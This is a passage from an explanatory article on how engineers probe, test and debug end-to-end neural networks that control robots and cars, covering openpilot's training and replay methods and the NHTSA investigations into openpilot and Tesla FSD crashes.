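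The robot failed every time on the route from point 4 to point 5. The short plan may contribute to such failures, since a plan that is sound for the next few metres can still lead into a dead end, and the robot would then make the same mistake on every attempt. Finding a short plan in the memory doesn't prove this. A fault that returns every time is convenient to debug, because engineers can move the start, the goal or the furniture, one at a time, until the robot gets through.

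Probes can also distinguish the actual state of the world from the network's estimate of it. *SleepWalking* (2026) applied them to controllers for legged robots that walk without cameras and have to infer the shape of the ground. On a four-legged Unitree Go1, the network's reconstruction of the terrain was easier to read from the activations than the real terrain was. A probe for the true value of one quantity, the edge of a step, did worse than always guessing the average. After a stumble, an engineer would want both readings, because a wrong reconstruction needs a different repair from a correct one that the controller handled badly.

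### Whether the robot uses what a probe can read

If a robot clips a door frame and a probe shows that its memory contained the frame in the right place, the network may still never have used that part of its memory to steer. Investigators therefore can't conclude from the probe that perception worked and planning failed, a conclusion they could draw from the records of a modular system. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that activations can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that later layers never use. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the problem to the method. Researchers train the probe separately, after the original model is finished, so the probe's accuracy measures a correlation, not how much the model depends on the probed information.

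To establish that a model uses a property, researchers have to change the model's activations and observe whether its behaviour changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) did this with language models by removing one property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations. It found that a property that is easy to detect with a probe may still play no part in the model's predictions.

Wijmans and colleagues tested how much their robots depended on memory by limiting it to the most recent steps. Success was nearly zero with a memory of one step and improved until the memory covered about a thousand steps, which is good evidence that the robots relied on events from long before. In a better-known test, they copied a robot's memory at the end of a trip into a second robot and sent it on the same trip. The second robot took shortcuts, and its path efficiency was 85 percent, compared with 63 percent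 for the first. However, they had trained the second robot to use such memories, so the result shows that the memory contained useful information about the layout, but not that the first robot had used all of it.

Janny and colleagues also set their robot's memory to zero. This kind of test can show that a robot depends on its memory, but not whether the map or the plan matters, because it erases both. They supplemented it with Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides an output among the inputs by adding each input to every combination of the others and averaging the effect.

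More selective interventions exist, mostly in simpler settings. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, studied networks that navigate grid mazes. Performance collapsed when they put random values into the parts of the networks' memory that they could read, but not when they did the same to the rest. This comparison helps rule out the possibility that performance collapsed merely because the random values were unusual. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes to find the plan of a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, then altered the plan and confirmed that the network's moves changed. On physical hardware, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports changing a robot arm's behaviour by altering the activations of the model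 that controls it, without retraining. The arm did not have to navigate a building, but the result shows that such tests are possible outside simulation.

Even a selective intervention can give misleading results. According to *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), earlier studies found that attempts to remove information often leave some of it behind and can damage related properties. If an engineer erases information about a door frame from a robot's memory and the robot then hits the wall, she may have erased information about the wall as well. Probes are also limited to finding properties that someone chose to look for. Sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a few active features at a time, don't require that choice, but people must then work out what the features mean.

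### Explanations that correct the planner

One way around the problem is to build a planner that has to act on readable numbers. Stein (2021) did this in *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments* for a simulated robot that must reach an unseen goal in an unfamiliar building. A neural network makes estimates from images, and a written formula uses them to choose a route, so the design isn't purely end-to-end.

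The robot can explore beyond any boundary between known and unknown space, for example through a classroom door or along a hallway. For each option a, the network estimates the probability P that it leads to the goal, the cost R_S of reaching the goal that way if it does, and the cost R_E of exploring it if it turns out to be a dead end. The planner then calculates the expected cost of trying that option first:

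Q(a) = D(a) + P R_S + (1 − P)(R_E + Q′)

D(a) is the distance to the boundary, and Q′ is the lowest expected cost of the options that remain after the robot turns back. The planner chooses the option with the lowest Q.

If the robot enters the classroom, someone can ask why it didn't follow the hallway. The program adjusts the network's weights by gradient descent until the hallway has the lower expected cost, then reports which estimates changed most. In one maze, the explanation was roughly that the robot would have taken the other route if it had estimated a 36 percent chance of success on its chosen route, instead of 98 percent, and a 94 percent chance on the other, instead of 86 percent. This is a counterfactual explanation because it describes a change that would have led to a different decision. It is also faithful in a testable sense, because a planner with the adjusted weights does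 choose the other route.

Keeping the weights adjusted for an explanation can also correct the planner. Stein took the 50 trials in which the learned planner had done worst compared with a simple, non-learning planner that treats unknown space as empty. In each, he intervened once, at the start of the longest run of bad decisions. When the program could adjust all the estimates, 43 of the 50 corrections succeeded, and the average distance fell by 25 percent. When it could adjust only the four most important estimates, which shortens the explanation, 37 succeeded. Even with all the estimates available, the corrected robot travelled about 9 percent further than the simple planner on these trials. However, these trials were chosen because the learned planner had done badly on them, and over 1,000 ordinary trials its routes were 9 percent shorter than the simple planner's.

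This repair is more precise than retraining on extra examples, but it has limits. The correct choice came from an oracle, a program with full knowledge of the building, which a real engineer would not have. The adjustment changes weights that all the estimates share, so it can alter decisions elsewhere. The explanation also covers only the estimates. In the maze, it showed that the network gave the chosen route a 98 percent chance, but not what in the image led to that number. Stein adds that a planner may perform best with inflated probabilities, which would mislead anyone who took them literally.

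Other designs read out a decision without making the robot act on the readout. Seong and Shim (2024), in *Self-Supervised Interpretable Sensorimotor Learning via Latent Functional Modularity*, built a network that drives a small radio-controlled car along corridors. A simple classifier reads the network's internal decision vector and displays it as, for example, "left turn" or "collision avoidance". They report no loss of driving performance, as expected, because the classifier only reads the vector. The vector does affect the steering, since the control module adds it to its own signals. But that module also receives the perception features directly, so the displayed decision may not fully explain the car's movement.

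### Failures of general-purpose models

Most of these studies concern networks built or trained for one setting. More recently, researchers have aimed for a general-purpose model that can steer many kinds of robot through places it has never seen, and the evidence on this effort is mainly about failures. *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (2022) gave an early warning when it tested robots in six homes. An end-to-end model found the requested object in 77 percent of simulated episodes but only 23 percent of episodes in the homes, while a modular system with learned parts improved from 81 percent in simulation to 90 percent in the homes.

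Later models do better in familiar places. *CARE* (2025) reports that two of them, NoMaD and ViNT, completed all ten trials in a familiar environment without a collision, but did worse around unfamiliar obstacles. To address this, it adds a separate component that shifts the planned path away from obstacles while the robot drives.

*Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?* (Guerrier, Soma and colleagues, 2026) tested five general-purpose models on two real robots, a tracked vehicle and the four-legged Spot. The models had learned by imitation and followed a series of photographs that the researchers took while driving the route by hand. The tracked vehicle had no collision protection, but Spot's built-in controller prevents collisions, so its doorway test isolates errors in finding the way. In that test, Spot had to leave through one door and enter the third door on the left, about 20 metres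 away.

| Model | Collisions, short corridor | Collisions, office loop | Doorway: runs in which the model signalled arrival | Doorway: average distance left (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 0 of 3 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 3 | 0.9 |
| ViNT | 0 of 3 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 5 | 3.1 |
| NoMaD | 3 of 3 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 8.0 |
| NaviBridger | 2 of 3 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 5 | 11.2 |
| CrossFormer | 3 of 3 | Not tested | 5 of 5 | 10.6 |

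The corridor was less than four metres long. NoMaD signalled arrival in every doorway run, although it was on average eight metres from the goal. There were too few runs to rank the models, but they show that a confident arrival signal can be wrong.

Guerrier and colleagues concede that their results show what fails but not why. They suspect that the collisions happen because the training data contain too few obstacles and recoveries, the same shortage that NVIDIA's engineers tried to fill with side cameras. They suspect that the wrong-door errors come from the image encoder, the part of the network that condenses each picture, and suggest that the four weaker models share one. But by their own description, NaviBridger uses a different encoder, and ViNT and NoMaD behaved differently despite having the same one. A probe could test whether the encoder is at fault. If the probe can distinguish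 the third door from the first using the encoder's output, the information was available and the fault probably lies later in the network.

Without such tests, researchers sort failures by their symptoms. *NavWAM* (2026) compared three models over 24 real-world episodes each and labelled every failure "drift" or "collision" from video. One model drifted 13 times. The paper attributes this to heading errors that build up because the model does not correct its course. That is plausible, but the label records only where the robot ended up. A robot could drift because it misjudged its heading, mistook one room for another or lost track of the goal.

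Legged robots can fail in ways that a test of route-finding alone would miss. In *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) gave physically realistic simulated bodies to models that follow spoken-style instructions such as "go past the sofa". The models performed markedly worse because of collisions, falls, changes in lighting and a restricted view. *HumanoidVLN* (2026) ran four such models on four simulated humanoids. The average success rate was 21 percent on the Unitree H1 and between 32 and 37 percent on the others, so the same network can be much less reliable on another body. One model often passed close to its goal without stopping.

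In *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026), an agent without special training in navigation drove a four-legged Unitree Go2 through 31 exploratory episodes. It was often good at recognising things and at reasoning over short distances. Its failures came mostly from poor awareness of the robot's body, not checking whether a movement had happened, and losing track of places that had gone out of view. The agent also writes notes as it goes. In one simulated episode it wrote a readable and roughly correct note that the goal may have been near the first doorway, but it kept searching ahead and stopped 34 metres from the goal.

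### What an unexplained error can do

A robot that drives at 0.7 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared stops within 25 centimetres. The Uber car in Tempe was travelling at 20 metres per second and would have needed almost 30 metres to stop, even if it had immediately braked at the maximum rate its developers allowed. Per kilogram, it carried about 800 times as much kinetic energy as the robot. Stopping is also a safe response to almost any doubt for many indoor robots, whereas a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause a crash. The developers of a slow robot can therefore tolerate errors they cannot explain, provided that a simple, separate mechanism stops the robot before or at contact.

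This tolerance depends more on the robot's speed, weight and stability than on whether it is indoors. A loaded warehouse truck can crush someone at walking pace, and a humanoid that freezes mid-step may fall on the person beside it. *SkyDreamer* (2025) describes a racing drone that turns camera images directly into motor commands and reaches 21 metres per second, slightly faster than the car in Tempe. Its designers decode quantities such as the drone's position from the network's internal state, and use the decoded position to track its progress around the course. These values are useful to people mainly before and after a flight, because at that speed nobody could read them in time to intervene.

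The studies of slow robots also reveal little about injuries, because researchers usually keep people out of the way. *Revealing and Bridging the Physical Executability Gap in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) counted a Unitree Go2's trip as a success only if the robot touched nothing, but nobody else was in the navigation area. Guerrier and colleagues list not testing navigation around people as a limitation. A bump that leaves a mark on a door frame could knock over a toddler or someone with a walking frame, and a count of collisions with furniture does not show how often that would happen.

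## How openpilot's developers replay and correct failures

Openpilot is a driver-assistance system that car owners install themselves and use on public roads, where nobody can keep people clear of the car. Its maker, comma.ai of San Diego, sells a $999 device with cameras and a computer that sits on the windscreen and connects to the car's electronics. The company publishes openpilot's code and the weights of its driving network, and it described the training in a 2025 paper. Outsiders can therefore see more of how the company finds and corrects errors than they can with most carmakers.

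In October 2016 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) demanded information about comma.ai's first product and warned that it could prohibit the sale, Fortune (2016) reported. The company's founder, George Hotz, cancelled the product. About a month later the company released the software for anyone to use or change, according to *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), in the Chinese magazine 汽车商业评论.

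### What the network controls

Openpilot keeps a car in its lane and, on many models, controls its speed. The company's help page, *comma support*, compares openpilot to Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise. The driver may let go of the wheel but has to watch the road.

*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan et al., 2025) describes a driving model made of two networks. The first condenses images from a wide and a narrow camera into features. The second takes the features from the last two seconds and outputs a desired curvature, which sets how sharply the car turns, and a desired acceleration. Both networks also produce outputs a person can read, including lane lines, road edges, the car ahead and the predicted path of the model's own car.

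Openpilot shows the lane lines and road edges to the driver but does not use them to steer. If the car drifts over a line that the screen shows in the right place, an engineer learns that the features contained the line, but not why the steering did not keep the car from crossing it.

In the version that Goff and colleagues put on the road, the network only steered. A hand-written cruise control set the speed, using radar and the detected position of the car ahead. On some cars, openpilot leaves speed to the carmaker's cruise control. *Supported Cars*, comma.ai's list of 332 compatible models, shows which system controls speed on each model. On a 2016 Acura ILX, for example, openpilot runs the cruise control, but it won't accelerate below 26 mph or centre the car in its lane below 25 mph. An optional mode also makes some cars slow for red lights, stop signs and curves. Two cars with the same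 openpilot device may therefore use different software to brake.

Openpilot applies hand-written limits to the network's commands, capping how hard the car can brake and accelerate. These caps keep a bad command from being violent, but they don't check whether a command is right, so they would allow a gentle turn into an occupied lane. The driver can take over at once by pressing a pedal or the cancel button. Under a separate set of rules, a camera monitors the driver for distraction and sleep.

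### Practising on recorded roads

Goff and colleagues trained one version of the second network by plain imitation and tested it in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. Each test started the car slightly out of place and checked whether it settled into a sensible position in its lane. The network passed 5 of 24 tests. Its failures are the drift that Ross and Bagnell's bound describes, and the remedy was again to let the network make its own mistakes during training.

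The company built two simulators for this from its customers' recordings. The older one estimates the distance to everything in an image, then redraws the image from where the car would be if it had steered differently. The newer one is a world model, a network that generates the next camera image from the previous ones and the car's movement. The company trained the main version on 400,000 one-minute clips, more than 6,600 hours of driving.

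A practising network also needs the correct actions for situations that no human driver was in. In DAgger, an expert supplies them on request. Comma.ai uses a second network, which receives the last two seconds of images plus one second of the recording from further ahead, and computes a path that joins them. If the practising car has strayed towards the kerb, this path leads back to where the human driver ended up. The driving network learns to copy the resulting actions without receiving the future images. This is a clever substitute for an expert, but the human driver may have moved over for something that was not yet visible, and the driving network cannot learn to respond to something missing from its input.

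With the older simulator, the network learned to rely on a new wrong cause, using flaws in the redrawn images to predict the correct action. These flaws, such as smeared edges and misplaced reflections, get worse the further the simulated car is from the recorded one. Real camera images don't have them, so this cue is as useless on the road as the brake light on the dashboard.

To discourage this, Goff and colleagues limited how much information the first network could pass to the second. They added random noise to the features during training, so that each could carry at most

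C = ½ log₂(1 + S)

bits, where S is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. With S = 3, a feature carries one bit. The total was roughly 700 bits, or less than 90 bytes, in the hope that the network would spend them on the road and have none left for the flaws. But the limit applies to all information, and it could also squeeze out a faint detail that matters. The paper doesn't compare versions with and without it, so it is unclear how much it helped.

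Both simulators get some consequences of the network's actions wrong. In the older one, other cars don't react if the network's car swerves at them. The world model understates sideways movement. When the researchers made the car drift by half a metre, the generated images showed a smaller drift.

The older simulator is especially poor for teaching the network to brake, because the redrawn images are usable only within about four metres of the recorded position. If the human driver kept a steady speed and the network brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the simulated car falls four metres behind the recorded position in 1.6 seconds. This may be one reason the paper concentrates on steering.

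### From a bad drive to a new release

Suppose an owner reports that openpilot veers towards the exit lane on a stretch of motorway where the lane markings are worn. The developers start from the device's log, which includes video of the road and the car's speed, steering and cruise-control status. The device uploads some of this data by default, but owners can switch that off.

Next they replay the images through the same version of the network. If it again outputs a turn towards the exit, the command came from the network. If it outputs a straight path, the fault lies somewhere after the network, perhaps in a slow steering motor. The developers can also replay the images through a newer version to see whether it would have turned, but only until the two versions' paths diverge.

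Then they need more examples of the same fault, and to search for them they have to decide what it is. Worn paint is an obvious possibility, but a lorry in front of the car may have taken the exit, and the network may have learned to follow lorries. Searching for each would find different clips. The developers could test the two explanations by painting the lorry out of the images, or the lines back in, and replaying the result, but the process doesn't require this. They can add several hundred clips of worn paint, retrain, see the car hold its lane in the original recording, and close the report. If the lorry was the cause, another owner's car may make the same mistake when it follows a lorry past an exit.

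Retraining may also worsen driving that was sound before. Codevilla and colleagues found that even changing the random seed can do this. Comma.ai reduces the risk somewhat by keeping the first network fixed while training the second, so the features stay the same. But retraining the first network changes the input to everything after it.

Regression tests, which check that a new version still does what the old one did, are the main protection against this. Openpilot's public code includes a test called process replay, which runs recorded drives through individual programs and compares their output with stored results. It suits hand-written code, where an unintended change shows up as a difference. After retraining, nearly every output of the network differs a little, so an engineer has to judge which differences matter.

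Goff and colleagues therefore also tested the driving itself. The table compares the three versions of their steering network.

| Measure | Plain imitation | Practice in redrawn images | Practice in world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-position tests passed | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Lane-change tests passed | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Average path error on 1,500 recordings (lower is better) | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |
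| Share of distance that users drove with openpilot on | – | 48.1% | 52.5% |

A developer who relied on the recordings would have released the version that failed 19 of the 24 lane-position tests. After the move to the world model, the new version failed one of 20 lane-change tests, while the older one had passed them all. This may be a small regression, or it could be chance. Without knowing why the network failed, the developers can't rule out that it would also fail similar lane changes.

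The last row comes from about 87,000 trips by 500 users over roughly two months. The final test takes place on public roads, with the owner as the safety driver. The measure is somewhat useful because people switch off a system that keeps annoying them. But it is weak evidence of safety, because a driver who has stopped paying attention also leaves the system on.

A released fix can also fail. In November 2025 Waymo finished updating its robotaxis to stop them from passing school buses with flashing red lights. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the update.

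All the driving tests in comma.ai's paper concern steering. None of them puts a stopped car in the lane ahead.

### The investigation of September 2026

On September 21, 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of openpilot and the last three generations of comma.ai's hardware, an estimated 30,000 devices. The agency listed five crashes into slow or stopped vehicles in the same lane. Two crashes killed a total of three people, and four injured 11 others. In *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, Lambert (2026) found four of the five crash reports in the agency's public data. The missing report probably concerns the second fatal crash. The table lists the three crashes with the most public detail.

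| Crash | Car | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Missouri, September 2025 | 2020 Honda Accord | Struck a vehicle ahead at about 82 mph, causing serious injury |
| Louisiana, February 2026 | 2022 Toyota RAV4 | Struck a stopped emergency vehicle; two people died |
| Utah, July 2026 | 2021 Toyota Corolla | Struck a stopped car at about 56 mph |

The details of the Louisiana deaths come from a state police account that appears to describe the same crash. According to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch, an empty police car was stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on, and the two people who died were in the back of the Toyota.

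NHTSA has confirmed that the comma.ai system was on or engaged in "multiple crashes", so it may not have been controlling the car in all five. Its early view is that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles". The network may have failed to detect the stopped car, or it may have detected the car and the cruise control braked too late or not at all. If the cars ran the design in the 2025 paper, the network did not choose their speed, and the crashes would not strictly be failures of end-to-end driving. The network could still have contributed by failing to detect the car ahead.

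In its report on the Louisiana crash, comma.ai wrote that the device appeared to have been running third-party software, which IT之家 identifies as FrogPilot, a modified version of openpilot. *openpilot Documentation* explains that anyone setting up a device can install a modified version by entering its web address. Comma.ai forbids these versions from weakening the driver monitoring or removing the limits on commands, but the version on this device may not have complied. Even if the software was modified, comma.ai could still be responsible. 汽车商业评论 points out that a version with its own features may still use comma.ai's network and safety code, and the fault could lie in those.

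The Accord in Missouri struck the vehicle ahead at about 82 mph with its cruise control reportedly set to 80, so it seems that nothing had slowed it. Limited braking could have contributed to the crash only if the system had started braking late. Comma.ai warns that openpilot restricts how hard it can brake and that vehicles standing still in the lane may affect its cruise control. If the limit were 3.5 metres per second squared, about half the deceleration of a hard emergency stop, a car at 56 mph would need 90 metres to stop instead of 45.

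On some cars the manufacturer's cruise control would have handled the braking while openpilot only steered. Castillo (2026), in *NHTSA Investigates Comma AI Openpilot After Fatal Crashes*, repeats reports from Rivian owners, which he has not verified, that openpilot relied on the car's own radar to keep its distance. Public reports do not establish which system controlled the speed in the five crashes. Factory systems also have trouble with stopped vehicles, so the kind of crash is weak evidence of which part failed. The NTSB investigated two fatal crashes in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es, using Ford's own driver assistance, ran into stationary vehicles at highway speed, and Tesla has faced similar investigations.

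The driver in Missouri had fallen asleep, according to a police report and court documents that Honda cited. That would explain why no human braked, but not why the car kept going. Investigators still need to establish whether the driver monitoring was on, whether it detected that the driver was asleep, and what it did next. If openpilot controlled only the steering, it could sound an alarm or stop steering, and to stop steering at 80 mph with a sleeping driver may be more dangerous than to continue. NHTSA also quotes the company's advertised promise that openpilot "can drive for hours without intervention", and a driver who has had many such hours has less reason to expect to have to intervene in the next minute.

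Several of these causes may have combined, as they did in Tempe. Comma.ai did not answer TechCrunch's request for comment. Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* quotes NHTSA as saying it aims to evaluate both the system's performance and its safeguards. The agency may close the case or upgrade it to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. An upgrade would appear as a new entry in the agency's list of investigations. In early December 2026, none of the ten newest entries, which went back to October 23, was about comma.ai.

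The five crashes also do not show whether openpilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving. Comma.ai advertises more than 400 million miles of use, but drivers choose when to switch it on, and crashes that nobody connected with the device are missing from the count.

### What public code can explain

If the code and weights of both the modified and official versions are public, an investigator of the Louisiana crash could compare the two line by line. With the log, she could also run the recorded images through both versions and check whether either detected a car ahead. If neither detected the police car, the modifications would not be the reason the network missed it.

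She needs the log and the exact software version for this, and neither comes with the published code. Public crash reports may not help, because, as Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* notes, companies may omit the software version and the description of the crash.

Suppose she gets everything, and the replay shows that the network detected no car ahead until one second before the impact. She then knows that the fault lies in detecting the police car, which tells the developers where to work. She still doesn't know whether the flashing lights, the angle of the parked car or something else in the picture caused the error. She can read every weight, but none is labelled "police car", so she has to experiment, by removing the lights from the images or probing the features. Publication lets anyone run these experiments, not just the system's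 maker, but someone still has to run them. Uber's software in Tempe was private, yet investigators could explain most of what the car did from its modules' records.

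## Tesla's Full Self-Driving and crashes in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) covers about a hundred times as many cars in the United States as the estimated 30,000 devices that run openpilot. Anyone can download openpilot's network, but Tesla publishes neither FSD's code nor its weights. Despite its name, the version Tesla sells to owners is a driver-assistance system. It steers, brakes and changes lanes on city streets and freeways, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible for the car.

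Outsiders may be unable to explain a crash because nobody can interpret the network, because Tesla has withheld the records, or because the cameras never captured the hazard. Public arguments about FSD often treat these as one problem, but publishing the records would solve only the second.

### The puddle and the oncoming lane

Tesla chose an end-to-end model, accepting that it would be harder to debug, because its programmers could not write down how people want a car to drive. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025), a conference talk, illustrated the difficulty of writing this down with a video of a Tesla on a two-way road with a puddle in its lane. The oncoming lane is empty and the view is clear, so the car drives around the puddle on the wrong side of the road.

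A hand-written planner typically assigns a penalty to each undesirable action and picks the path with the lowest total. Driving on the wrong side needs a large penalty, or the car would do it on blind bends, but driving through water gets a small one, so the car would go through every puddle rather than cross into the other lane to avoid it. A programmer could make the wrong-side penalty depend on how far the car can see and whether anyone is coming. She would then have to decide what distance is enough, and write more rules for geese, since in another of the videos a Tesla backs up and drives around a group of them sitting in the road. A network that learns from human driving needs none of these rules, because the recorded drivers have already made the trade-offs.

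Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes a post in which Elluswamy wrote that robots trained on human data "learn values that are aligned with what humans value". This overstates how well the data reflects those values. Recordings show what drivers did, including rolling through stop signs and following too closely, so Tesla has to filter out whatever it doesn't want the network to copy. Training on recordings also gives up the convenience of written rules. A rule against entering the oncoming lane would fail at the puddle, but an engineer could read it and know that it applied at every junction.

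Elluswamy also gives technical reasons. Besides the loss of detail between modules, he says uncertainty is hard to carry through the whole system. A single network also processes each image in a predictable time, whereas branching code may take longer in some scenes.

Elluswamy estimates that 30 seconds of video from all the cameras, plus the route, speed and other readings, can amount to two billion tokens, the units in which the network takes in data. The network has to reduce these to about two, for steering and acceleration. Some inputs will coincide with the right action without being a reason for it, as the brake light did, and Elluswamy acknowledges the danger of such spurious correlations. To counter this, Tesla trains the network on rare events picked from the equivalent of 500 years of driving that its fleet generates every day. This is more promising than adding ordinary driving,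 which made the inertia problem worse in CARLA, but it doesn't show which inputs the network uses.

It can be hard to tell from a video why the network acted as it did. In another of Elluswamy's examples, a car ahead spins on a highway, hits the barrier and bounces back into the Tesla's lane. The Tesla brakes at about 4 metres per second squared before the other car hits the barrier. Elluswamy concludes that the network predicted the rebound. But it may have learned to brake for any vehicle at an odd angle, which would have produced the same video. An engineer could test which explanation is right by replaying the scene with open ground in place of the barrier.

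### What the readable outputs show

Tesla's engineers can get other outputs besides a steering angle from the driving network, such as a map of occupied space, the objects around the car, traffic lights, signs and road edges. They can also prompt it in plain language for an explanation of a decision.

The most elaborate output is a 3D reconstruction by Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as soft-edged blobs that a computer can draw from any angle. The usual method can take tens of minutes and works poorly on driving footage, because a car moving straight ahead films everything from nearly the same direction. Tesla's network outputs the blobs directly, in milliseconds according to Teslarati, and labels what they belong to. An engineer can rotate the scene and check how much room the car left beside an obstacle.

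Suppose a Tesla passes too close to a pedestrian, and the reconstruction shows him in the right place. As with openpilot's lane lines, the engineer learns that the network had the information, but not whether the steering depended on it. If the reconstruction omits him, information about him may still have reached the steering.

The outputs therefore show what else the network can compute about a scene, not what caused a decision. Elluswamy does not describe a test, like those on indoor robots, that changes the information and checks whether the steering changes with it. He says the outputs give "some guarantees" about safety, but also that only the control action matters in the car. A correct map of the pedestrian cannot guarantee safety unless another component uses it to check the path.

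The same caution applies to answers in words. When there is time, the network can write out its reasoning before it acts. The words might then influence the action, but only an experiment could show whether they do.

Readable outputs are still a good place to start debugging. If the reconstruction usually omits the pedestrian in near misses at dusk but rarely omits anyone in other cases, engineers have reason to look first at how the network handles dusk.

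### Replaying an old failure

Elluswamy calls evaluation the hardest part of the work, because a network can score very well on recordings and still drive badly. Tesla has therefore trained another network as a simulator. It takes past images and the car's next action and generates what all eight cameras would record. Like comma.ai's world model, the simulator can learn from any recorded driving, good or bad. Tesla connects it to the driving network for closed-loop tests.

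In one demonstration, the original car had passed a little too close to a pedestrian. When Tesla ran a newer network in the same scene, the car began to move over as soon as the pedestrian emerged from behind another car. Engineers can also alter a scene. In another example, they made a vehicle that had stayed in its lane cut across the Tesla's path, while the rest of the traffic moved as before. Elluswamy presents this as a way to create harder tests, but such controlled changes could also show what the network responds to.

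The replay shows that the new network gives this pedestrian more room in this simulator, but it doesn't identify the old network's mistake. Elluswamy also gives no figures on how closely the simulator's results match those of real cars, a comparison that Xiaomi made for its own simulator.

Glare is difficult to test with this kind of replay. If low sun has turned part of the image white, the recording doesn't contain the vehicle behind the white patch. Engineers can feed the original images to a newer network and see whether it slows down. But once the simulated car takes a different path, the simulator has to generate what the cameras would have recorded, including the moment when the hidden vehicle comes into view. Those generated images may determine whether the simulated car stops in time.

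### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

On October 17, 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD after Tesla reported four crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) attributes the poor visibility to conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian and another injured someone.

The pedestrian, a 71-year-old woman, died on Interstate 17 in Arizona in November 2023. According to the police account in EnergyCapital, two vehicles had collided and blocked the left lane. A Toyota stopped there, and two people got out to help with traffic control. A Tesla Model Y then hit the Toyota and the woman. The police blamed the sun in the Tesla driver's eyes, so the driver, who was supposed to back up the cameras, apparently couldn't see well either. Electrek's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal ‘Full Self-Driving’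 pedestrian crash* reports that Tesla later settled a lawsuit by the woman's family on undisclosed terms, which removed one chance for the technical evidence to come out in court.

This death may not be a failure of end-to-end driving, because the car may still have been running Tesla's older code. Understanding AI wrote in December 2025 that Tesla had scrapped that code "a couple of years ago", which is close to the date of the crash. NHTSA has since asked Tesla for the software version in every crash under investigation.

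On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then it had counted nine crashes, still with one death and one injury, and was examining six more incidents. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* explains that an engineering analysis is normally the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall, and that NHTSA typically finishes it within 18 months.

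The investigators had also changed how they described the problem. In 2024 they called it a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the new stage, describes it as a failure to detect that visibility has degraded the system and to warn the driver. This is easier to investigate because a timestamped log is enough to establish that a warning came too late, whereas finding out why a network kept driving when its camera image was white requires experiments on the network.

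### A detector for blinded cameras

A driving network produces a steering angle and an acceleration for any image, just as the planner VAD produced paths from blank images. Unless the network has learned to slow down in glare, something else has to detect that the image is poor. Imitating people might teach it to keep its speed when glare turns part of the image white, because a human driver in the same glare can often lower the sun visor and see well enough not to slow down. No public evidence shows whether this has happened with FSD.

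Tesla introduced a detector for poor visibility when it began to drop radar in mid-2021 and rely on cameras alone. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for the training data and thresholds of two versions, the Vision Failsafe and the Vision Failsafe Ranker. Both therefore seem to be trained classifiers that score each situation and act if the score passes a threshold. FSD could then keep driving, alert the driver or hand over control. The investigation excludes conditions that a car can overcome with its own equipment, such as ordinary rain with its wipers and darkness with its headlights.

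A warning is useful only if it comes early enough. A driver who takes r seconds to react, and then brakes at a steady rate a from speed v, needs the warning at least

t = r + v / (2a)

seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle. At 30 metres per second (67 mph), with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, this comes to 4.6 seconds, or about 140 metres. In thick fog nobody can see an obstacle that far away, so the detector has to respond to the fog itself. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the detector missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or FSD gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

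NHTSA found additional crashes in Tesla's answers, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency presumably learned this from FSD's readable outputs. The finding doesn't show whether the images still contained enough detail to detect the vehicle.

Tesla could lower the threshold to catch more cases, but this would also cause more false alarms. Suppose dangerous glare occurs in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and the detector catches 95 percent of those minutes but also raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the others. Only about 9 percent of its alarms would be genuine, and drivers will soon ignore the alarms. A similar worry about false alarms led Uber to suppress hard braking for one second.

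In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA has asked why. It has also asked how many correct alarms, false alarms and misses the detector produced, which would be more useful for judging the detector than a description of its inner workings. NHTSA's letter lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes this has less reason to take over when the road disappears from view.

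### What three crashes out of nine can prove

In June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA, Tesla began developing an update to the detector. It later analysed the nine crashes and told the agency that the update "may have affected" three of them if it had been installed in the cars.

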